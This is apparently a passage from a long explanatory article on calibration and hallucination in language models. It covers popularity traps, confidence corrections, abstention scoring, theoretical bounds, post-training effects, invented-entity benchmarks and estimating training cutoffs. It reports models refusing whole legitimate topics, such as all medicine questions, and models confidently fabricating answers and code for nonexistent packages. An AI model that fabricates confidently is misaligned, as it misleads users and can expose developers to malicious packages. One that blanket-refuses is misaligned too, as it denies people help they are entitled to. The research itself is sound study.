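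| Model and version | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Baseline | 57.3% | 81.0% | +23.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Popular Trap | 64.2% | 83.6% | +19.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Reverse Control | 55.7% | 79.6% | +23.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Baseline | 32.7% | 82.5% | +49.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Popular Trap | 38.0% | 82.6% | +44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Reverse Control | 33.1% | 81.7% | +48.6 |

Both models were slightly less overconfident when the wrong options were popular. On MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B's gap hardly changed, going from 31 points in the Baseline to 32 in the Popular Trap.

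The trap did lower stronger models' accuracy. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% on the Baseline to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. On the Reverse Control, both scored about two points above their Baseline. These results are better evidence that popular options attract wrong choices, because the questions and right answers stayed the same. But Abdallah and colleagues had no token probabilities for these models, so the results don't show whether confidence fell too.

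The two main findings about rare facts are compatible because they concern different parts of the question. A rare subject makes the right answer harder to recall but lowers confidence only a little. If the model then produces a name it associates with the subject, its confidence may stay high. The evidence for this second step is weaker and consists mainly of the correlations for films and songs. PopMCQ shows that popular options can mislead some models, but not that they make models more overconfident overall.

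### Correcting confidence for rare facts

Chen and colleagues sorted the questions into eight groups and learned a separate correction rule for each, whereas an ordinary correction uses a single learned rule for all questions, such as lowering every 90% confidence to 60%. A decision tree formed the groups from the model's internal representation of each question, so the method needs access to the model's internals but no popularity data. They fitted the groups and rules on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

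For Mistral-7B's answers about composers, the ordinary correction lowered the Brier score from 0.242 to 0.203, on a scale from 0 to 2, but grouping loss rose slightly, from 0.010 to 0.011. The group-wise correction lowered the Brier score further, to 0.190, and the estimated grouping loss to zero. It also improved calibration across popularity bands, although the tree did not use popularity to form its groups.

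The extra benefit depended on how much the groups differed. With verbalized confidence on the same composer questions, the group-wise method improved the Brier score to 0.266, from 0.341 with the ordinary correction. On birth dates, with agreement among answers as the confidence measure, it made almost no difference (0.1025 and 0.1021). The method had no advantage on open-ended questions with long answers.

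Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a model's answer was right from the model's confidence and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. The network reduced ECE from 0.356 to 0.050, but it reached 0.052 with confidence alone, and a standard correction without popularity data reached 0.038. Popularity data improved discrimination instead, raising AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

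The article count alone correctly classified 88% of the film answers as right or wrong, compared with 82% for token probability. But getting the count requires searching Wikipedia for the model's answer, so the improvement comes partly from looking up the fact. The gains were much smaller when models estimated the popularity measures themselves.

The corrections also became less reliable on new kinds of questions. With the original mix of right and wrong answers, the network that used confidence alone had an ECE of 0.031 when Ni and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same kind of question. When they fitted it on one kind, such as films, and tested it on another, its average ECE rose to 0.137. Adding the article count didn't lower the ECE, which was 0.147, although AUROC still improved a little.

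Large gains on specially built questions need similar caution. Abdallah and colleagues designed a correction to lower the probability of popular options. It raised average accuracy on the Popular Trap questions from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always choosing the least popular option would score 100% on those questions. On the Baseline questions, the same correction raised accuracy from 42.5% to 49.6%.

### What abstention scores show

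Some tests of factual knowledge score declining to answer higher than giving a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in 2025, covers specialist subjects such as law and medicine. Its main index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention, then scales the total to run from −100 to 100. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

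SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers released the same year, uses an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among the questions the model attempted. If c is the number of right answers,

F1 = 2c / (all questions + attempted questions)

Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions, and neither gives a partly right answer:

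| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Omniscience index | Hallucination rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 400 | 100 | 10 | 80% | 0.53 |
| Model B | 300 | 100 | 600 | 20 | 14% | 0.43 |

Model B does better on the index and Model A does better on F1 because the two scores reward different amounts of caution. Under the index, answering improves the expected score if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Under F1, a guess helps if that chance is more than half the current F1, which for Model A is about 26%.

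Neither score uses a confidence figure, so neither measures calibration. Model A gets 56% of its attempted answers right. Its average confidence would match its accuracy if it gave each attempted answer 56% confidence, and it would be overconfident by 39 points if it gave each one 95%, but its scores in the table would be the same in both cases. A high hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model can't detect when its answers are likely to be wrong, because it may detect this and answer anyway.

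Abstentions can help show whether a model responds to rarity. A tester could group questions by their subjects' page views, then compare how often the model declines to answer in each group and how accurate its attempted answers are. If the model declines more often on rare subjects and its attempted answers stay about as accurate, the extra abstentions have offset its weaker knowledge. If the accuracy of its attempted answers falls sharply, it has abstained too little. Asking for a probability with every answer would show whether its confidence fell as well.

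## Why confidence stays high when knowledge runs out

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, comparisons between answers, or rewards for answers that pass a check. Pretraining explains why models get rare facts wrong, but their high confidence in those wrong answers seems to come mostly from post-training.

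### From writing statements to judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model will produce plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations", even if its training text contains no errors. Its proof links writing true statements to the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is true.

The judging test is half true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half false ones, drawn at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Let E be the set of plausible falsehoods and V the set of valid statements. Any language model can act as a judge if we accept the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and reject the others. Kalai and colleagues prove that

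error rate when writing ≥ 2 · (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of its own output that the model would accept and the share of the training distribution that it would accept.

One of the judge's two possible mistakes is accepting a falsehood, which happens only if the model writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|. That falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in judging.

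The judge can also reject true statements. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 20% of the training distribution. If δ is close to zero, the judge must also reject about 20% of what the model writes. Nearly all of these rejected statements must be false, because few true statements are available and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it rewards the model for giving high probability to the training text. If δ were large, the model could raise that probability by scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together.

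### The singleton rate

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing many of them doesn't help predict another. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

This builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds someone records are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared in training. With at least 99% probability,

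error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

A training set might contain 100 million true statements about the birthdays of invented people, with 20 million people appearing once each and another 5 million appearing 16 times each. The singleton rate is then 20%, because 20 million of the 100 million statements are about people who appear only once, even though those people make up 80% of everyone in the set.

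If the model is then asked about people drawn with the same frequencies as in the training data, about 20% of the questions will concern people who weren't in that data, even if the model can reproduce every date that was, including those that appeared only once. A guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the model will get about 20% of all questions wrong. When used to judge whether a date is correct, it would reject every date for the unseen people, including the true one. It would therefore misjudge 20% of the true dates, which make up half the test, for an error rate of 10% on the whole test. Doubling that gives 20%, which matches the error rate on the questions.

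The formal guarantee is a little weaker. With 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18%. At the same singleton rate, the minimum falls to 7.7% with 1 million statements, and with 10,000 the formula doesn't guarantee any minimum.

The bound also assumes that the training data are free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. When the assumption that facts have no pattern fails, a model can make fewer errors, since it can often guess an unknown person's nationality from their name.

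### Can a model that abstains escape the bound?

A calibrated model in the birthday example would give each possible date for an unseen person a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%. Its answers would be right about 0.3% of the time, so its low confidence would be accurate. The bound therefore implies that a model will make errors, but not that it will be confident in them.

Suppose instead that the model answers "I don't know" about every person missing from its training text. It makes no errors, but if the training text always gave a date, the model no longer matches that text, so δ rises to 0.2 and the lower bound falls to zero. The model is now miscalibrated relative to its training text, but its confidence in the dates it does give can still be perfectly calibrated.

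Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, because a base model learns how often the phrase appears in the text, which may not match how often the model itself lacks the answer.

This difference between two kinds of calibration explains a claim in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026): "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". The claim concerns δ, which compares the model's output with its training text at a single probability threshold. It doesn't mean that a good assistant should misjudge how likely its answers are to be right.

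Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include questions or abstentions. A model can avoid false answers by declining to answer. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and calls hallucinations inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point.

*Innovation* (2026) raises a more technical problem with the earlier work. One version of that bound becomes vacuous for large training sets unless one assumes something about how probability is spread over unseen statements. The 2025 bound behaves differently because its correction for sample size shrinks as N grows.

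The singleton rate also fails to explain some well-known errors, such as the references that models have often invented. Books and articles usually appear in many places, including publishers' pages and reference lists, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues reply in the 2026 version that a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee few errors, because it sets only a lower bound on the error rate. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

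### Why tests reward guessing

Assistants still guess, even though a model can escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of most tests, which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In their 2025 paper, nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

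A penalty for wrong answers changes this. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the tester can subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score at p = 60% | At p = 80% | At p = 95% |
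|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2.)

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In the 2026 version, they tested this idea with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

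When the question didn't state the scoring rule, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, although its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question stated the rule, a version of the method that never abstained when wrong answers carried no penalty improved scores at every penalty level.

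The models also answered too often when they were instructed not to. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

These results show what the scores reward, but not how much of the models' guessing comes from such scores, because the experiment involved no training. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to normal use. An incentive to answer is also not an incentive to be confident, since a model could guess a birthday and add that the guess is almost certainly wrong.

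### What post-training does to confidence

The earliest evidence on this came from comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that calibration worsened after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues' later results on open questions, described in the first section, are consistent with this.

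In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors, which they defined as wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters. The third column below is calculated from their counts.

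| Model | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of that increase arose because the post-trained models were confident more often, including when they were right. In the third column, which allows for this, the base models' most confident answers were wrong 3% or 4% of the time, about the 5% expected at 95% confidence, while the post-trained models' were wrong 11% to 26% of the time.

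The exact sizes are doubtful because the preprint's tables disagree. Accuracy falls after post-training in the main table but rises in a breakdown by question set. Depending on the table, the base version of Mistral-7B has 97, 63 or 1,615 confident errors, and the increase for Qwen3-8B is 35-fold or 10-fold.

The prompts also differed. The base models saw two worked examples before each question, while the post-trained models received the question in a chat format. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three post-trained models without the chat format and still found 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as in the base models. The templates in their appendix show that these prompts lacked the worked examples, although they describe the prompts as identical to the base models'. Some of the remaining difference could therefore come from the prompt.

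In Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, confident errors rose with each stage of further training. The base model made 63, which increased to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so length can't explain the trend.

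### Confident errors on rare and common facts

Huang and colleagues tested rare facts with PopQA and common ones with TriviaQA, a set of questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Post-trained models made confident errors about 2 to 2.5 times as often on PopQA as on TriviaQA. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 9.4% on PopQA and 4.6% on TriviaQA.

Researchers took 500 confident errors from each of two post-trained models and checked where the true answer ranked among the model's candidates for the first token.

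| Model and question set | Median rank of true answer | In the top 5 | Outside the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6% |

When these models were confidently wrong about a common fact, the right answer often ranked just below the one they chose. For rare facts it usually ranked much lower, so choosing the second or third candidate would seldom help. But the two question sets also differ in wording and kinds of answer, and PopQA contains some popular subjects, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

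Asking the model again often didn't expose the error either. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers with moderate randomness, about 68% of Mistral-7B's confident errors and 72% of Qwen3-8B's persisted. Agreement among ten answers separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516. This was a hard test because it excluded the answers on which the model was less sure.

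Huang and colleagues trace the problem to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO rewards the model for making the gap between the two answers' probabilities wider than it was in the starting model. Widening the gap more always earns some additional reward, though less each time, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. They argue that the model can widen the gap by becoming more certain, without learning any new facts.

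Their own experiments suggest this is only part of the cause. A version of DPO that limits the gap reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the training data, but by only 2% after one. In Tülu 3, confident errors had already quadrupled before preference training began.

All of these models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones. The four much stronger models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 test also answered too readily, but that test measured whether they answered, not the probabilities they gave.

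## Entities that do not exist or appeared after training

Questions about invented entities test whether a model declines to answer when it has no information. A made-up film has no director, so any name the model gives is wrong, and the tester can score the answer without an answer key or access to the training data. But the test does not detect when a model wrongly rejects real entities. A model that treats every unfamiliar name as invented would get a perfect score, even though it would be wrong about a remote village or a film released last month.

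### How PhantomBench invents concepts

Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 concepts for *PHANTOMBENCH*, including 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 named entities such as festivals, elections and accidents. To make a term, they replaced half the words of a real one with other real words or with blends. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". To make an entity, they joined a common pattern to a rarer phrase from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner".

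They then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of web pages, books, academic papers and code with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They kept only names with no exact match in any of four styles of capitalization. The lack of a match is good evidence that a concept doesn't exist, but not proof, because a small local event may be missing from the collection. Dolma also ends in 2023, so some of the names may have come into use since.

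Two people rated the invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones. The invented entities were also plausible but less specific. A model might reject some of them, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", just because they are oddly worded.

Jung and Gonen asked in some prompts whether the concept exists. In others, they presupposed that it does and asked what it means, when it originated or where it happened. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each response was an abstention. They call the share of responses that were not abstentions the "hallucination rate". Their rate counts every question, unlike the AA-Omniscience measure of the same name.

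### Asking whether a thing exists and assuming that it does

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters took the whole test. On average they failed to abstain on 16.2% of the existence questions and 33.4% of the meaning questions. Across all questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Jung and Gonen gave more models a subset of about 1,000 invented entities, with these failure rates:

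| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
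| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

With little reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B accepted only 5% of the invented entities when asked whether they existed, but it failed to abstain on 80% of the questions about where they were or took place. A model may therefore say an entity doesn't exist when asked directly, yet still answer a question that assumes it does, which is the kind users usually ask.

Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen 3 improved as it grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters but got worse at 32 billion, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one on all four kinds of question about entities.

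The three open reasoning settings in the table had high failure rates except on existence questions, but these models also differ from the others in training, so reasoning may not be the cause. GPT-OSS failed less often with more reasoning. Part of that drop could be a selection effect, because Jung and Gonen excluded cases where the medium setting ran out of tokens before answering.

Specialist training also had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B failed 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general version. On invented legal terms, a legal version of Mistral 7B failed 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the general version.

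An abstention can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false claims about related concepts in 11 of them.

### Do invented concepts stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones, which are harder to test because reliable answers are scarce. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept set. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts (at most 15 matches in the Dolma corpus) and 0.322 with those for common concepts (at least 500 matches).

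When abstaining, most models showed a similar mix of admitting ignorance, suggesting another spelling and guessing from the parts of the name for both rare and invented concepts. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but replied that it had no particular date or place.

A tester could therefore use invented concepts to predict which models will answer freely about rare ones. The correlation doesn't show how often those answers would be wrong, because a model may have learned something about a rare concept but can't have learned about an invented one. It also doesn't show whether the model would be overconfident.

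### How many fabrications come with a warning

The PhantomBench rate, like most hallucination rates, does not distinguish confident fabrications from those with a warning that they may be wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

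In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. Some named a software package that doesn't exist, and others required something mathematically impossible. Overall, 54% of responses contained fabrications and 31% were refusals. Most of the rest were sound answers where refusal was unnecessary, such as those correcting a misspelled package name.

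Sixty-six percent of the fabrications came with no warning. Another 19% came with a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but the model still wrote the code. These shares are approximate, because the automated judge and a human agreed on the type of fabrication in only 67% of the 42 cases that both classified.

Warnings were probably less common for invented packages. By the study's counts, about one in eight fabrications came with a warning when the code would fail because it used something nonexistent, compared with about one in four when the code could run but came with a false claim about what it did. The second kind occurred mostly with mathematically impossible tasks.

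Hedging was more common in the stronger models. Hedges appeared in 4% of fabrications from the two oldest models and 29% of those from the three models that fabricated least. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to detect a problem before they learn to act on it. Across all 17 models, though, the relationship between model strength and hedging was weak and could be due to chance.

Fabrication fell with model size much more on impossible tasks than on invented names. From the smallest to the largest size group, the rate fell from 84% to 32% on theoretical impossibilities and from 88% to 61% on packages and other software features that don't exist. Dasu and colleagues ran the smaller models at reduced numerical precision, which could explain part of the difference between size groups.

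The fabrication rate also depended on the package name and how the request was worded. Models fabricated code for 94% of requests that named a plausible but nonexistent JavaScript package, but for only 14% of requests that misspelled a real package's name. They fabricated code for 64% of requests presented as internal documentation, compared with 43% of requests from someone learning the language. This is dangerous in practice because an attacker can register a package name that models often accept and wait for developers to install it.

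### A model that refuses everything passes

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested the same 13 models on invented names and on questions with real answers. They made some names by swapping words between real species names or between real medicine names, and checked these against databases. They had language models make up others, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and checked those with a web search. The questions with real answers came from Wikipedia pages, which they assumed were in the training data.

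| Model | Accepted invented names | Declined real questions | Wrong when it answered real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% | 81% |

Llama 3.1 8B did much better than GPT-4o on invented names, but much of its advantage may come from declining more often in general, since it also declined 83% of the real questions. The Gemma 2 models are the clearest example of this problem. They refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented, so their refusals on invented medicines don't show whether they recognized the names.

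Bang and colleagues count every refusal to answer a real question as a false refusal. That is too strict for judging calibration, since a model may not retain every fact in its training data. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on almost half of the questions it attempted, so it might also have been wrong on many of those it declined.

The controls in Dasu and colleagues' study are a better check for blanket refusal. Each one changes an impossible request just enough to make it possible, for instance by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. Models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 such requests. If the real packages are well known, however, this result is weak evidence of how the models would treat an obscure or newly published package.

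### Signals for known entities inside the model

A model could detect that a name is unfamiliar and still answer a question about it. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in models' internal activity.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components that each tend to respond to one kind of input. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four kinds of entity, some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the components for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" and for the film title "20 Angry Men".

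When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened an unknown-name component in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly every question about unknown entities and could also refuse questions about famous ones. Removing the component's influence made refusals much rarer. Strengthening a known-name component reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

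The components came from the base model, before any training to refuse, so post-training seems to have used an existing signal. The unknown-name component also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which interfered with recalling facts about it.

But the signal had little effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know" a given entity, "yes" was the more likely answer even for unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name component for known entities made "yes" less likely, and strengthening the known-name component for unknown entities made it slightly more likely.

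Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a group of "can't answer" components in Claude 3.5 Haiku that appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Components for known entities suppress them, which allows the model to answer. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologized and declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-entity components during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

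This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity components were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognizing Karpathy's name had apparently been enough to switch off the refusal.

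Lindsey and colleagues present these as selected cases in one model and say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their interventions also had to be strong, and activating the unknown-name components was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

Parts of familiar names might cause the same error. All 13 models in HalluLens accepted invented names built from those of real species and medicines more often than the names of shops, events and products made up by language models. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the first set and 19% of the second. A misfiring signal could explain the difference, but so could the sets' different subjects, and Bang and colleagues did not examine the models' internals.

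### When the unfamiliar name is real

A signal that a model doesn't know a name can't show whether the name is invented or just new. Ferrando and colleagues tested their known-name and unknown-name components on 283 song titles from after the models' training cutoff. The unknown-name components were active more often than usual, and the known-name components less often. This correctly indicated that the models didn't know the songs, but a model would be wrong to conclude that the songs don't exist.

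Without a search, a model should give the same answer about an invented song as about one released last week, unless the title contains a clue. It should reply that it doesn't recognize the title, which may be invented, obscure or too recent. Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to this when asked about Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's co-authors. It replied that he might be a researcher but that it had no reliable information about a specific paper of his.

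To catch both errors, a test needs invented names, rare real names and real names that first appeared after the cutoff, all from the same categories and in the same question format. The tester can then score each response as follows:

| Response | Invented name | Rare or new real name |
|---|---|---|
| Gives details without a warning | False acceptance | Check the details |
| Gives details with a warning | Hedged false acceptance | Check the details and record the warning |
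| Doesn't recognize the name | Correct | Abstention |
| Claims that the entity doesn't exist | Correct | False denial |

Dating a new entity requires care, because a film, for example, may have had years of publicity before its release. Testing a later model whose training data cover the entity also helps. If the later model recognizes the name and the earlier one answers that the entity does not exist, the entity's newness is a likely reason, although the two models will also differ in other ways.

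### Scoring a probability of existence

The table above, PhantomBench, HalluLens and the code study all count what models do. To measure calibration, a tester can ask the model how likely it is that a named entity exists, then score the answer against 1 for a real name and 0 for an invented one. A tester with access to token probabilities can instead ask directly whether the entity exists and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Ferrando and colleagues made this comparison, but asked whether the model knew the entity. If a song is real but unfamiliar to the model, the right answer to that question is "no", even though the song exists.

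Suppose a test has 100 names of each kind, and three models give these probabilities that the entities exist:

| Model | Invented | Rare real | New real | Brier score, invented names only | Brier score, all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.60 |
| B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.31 |
| C | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 |

On invented names alone, A and B look almost perfect and C looks no better than chance. On all 300 names, C is best. It gives 50% to 200 names, half of which are real, so it is exactly calibrated on them, while B gives the same names only 5%. B and C have the same AUROC, 0.75, because both recognize the rare names and neither can distinguish the new names from the invented ones. Without the new names, B would score 0.006 and C 0.13, so a test that used only invented names and older real ones would favour a model that rates every new name as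 probably invented.

The right probability for an unfamiliar name also depends on what share of such names are real. The example has equal numbers of new and invented names, so 50% is correct. People usually ask about things that exist, and if 95% of the unfamiliar names in their questions were real, C's 50% would be 45 points too low. A tester should therefore estimate how often each of the three kinds of name will appear in use before combining the results.

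## Facts that changed after the training cutoff

If a country appoints a new finance minister after a model's training cutoff, the model may still give the former minister's name with high confidence. It has no such outdated answer to a question about a new company or song. To be calibrated, the model has to account for how much time has passed since the cutoff and how often facts of that kind change.

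### Estimating when a model's knowledge ends

A tester needs a model's training cutoff to know whether a fact changed after training, but the developer's published date is only a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish this date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may cover only pretraining, while preference data from later stages leak a little information about more recent events. The release date is a safer upper limit, but it is less reliable for a model available only through the developer's servers.

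*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) estimates models' training cutoffs from their answers to questions about the news. The researchers had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then kept 1,713, about seven per week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. Each tested model had to answer briefly or reply "I don't know", and another model scored the answers from 0 to 2. The researchers then put the scores in date order and ran a changepoint algorithm, which looks for dates at which the average score shifts and doesn't require the number of shifts to be set in advance.

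| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own claim | Estimated drops | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Mar 2023 | 81% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | July 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
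| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

The cutoff dates that the models themselves gave were the least reliable. GPT-OSS 120B gave a cutoff two years before the estimated drop but still attempted about two-thirds of the questions about later events.

Many models' average scores dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may reflect separate training stages. But 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, had a drop in February 2023, and so many developers probably didn't end a training stage in the same month. A shared source of web text, or a change in the kind of news the questions covered, could also explain the February drops.

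A drop in the score also doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge, because it may decline questions about events after its official cutoff even if it has read about them. The automated judge could also give a high score to a wrong reply that sounded reasonable, such as one saying that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025. Such errors add noise but rarely hide a large drop.

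The safest test of changed facts uses only changes that happened after the model's release and leaves out the uncertain months before it. The tester also needs to know when each change became public. A legislature may pass an amendment months before it takes effect, so the training data can describe a change that had not yet happened when training ended.

### Building a test from dated records
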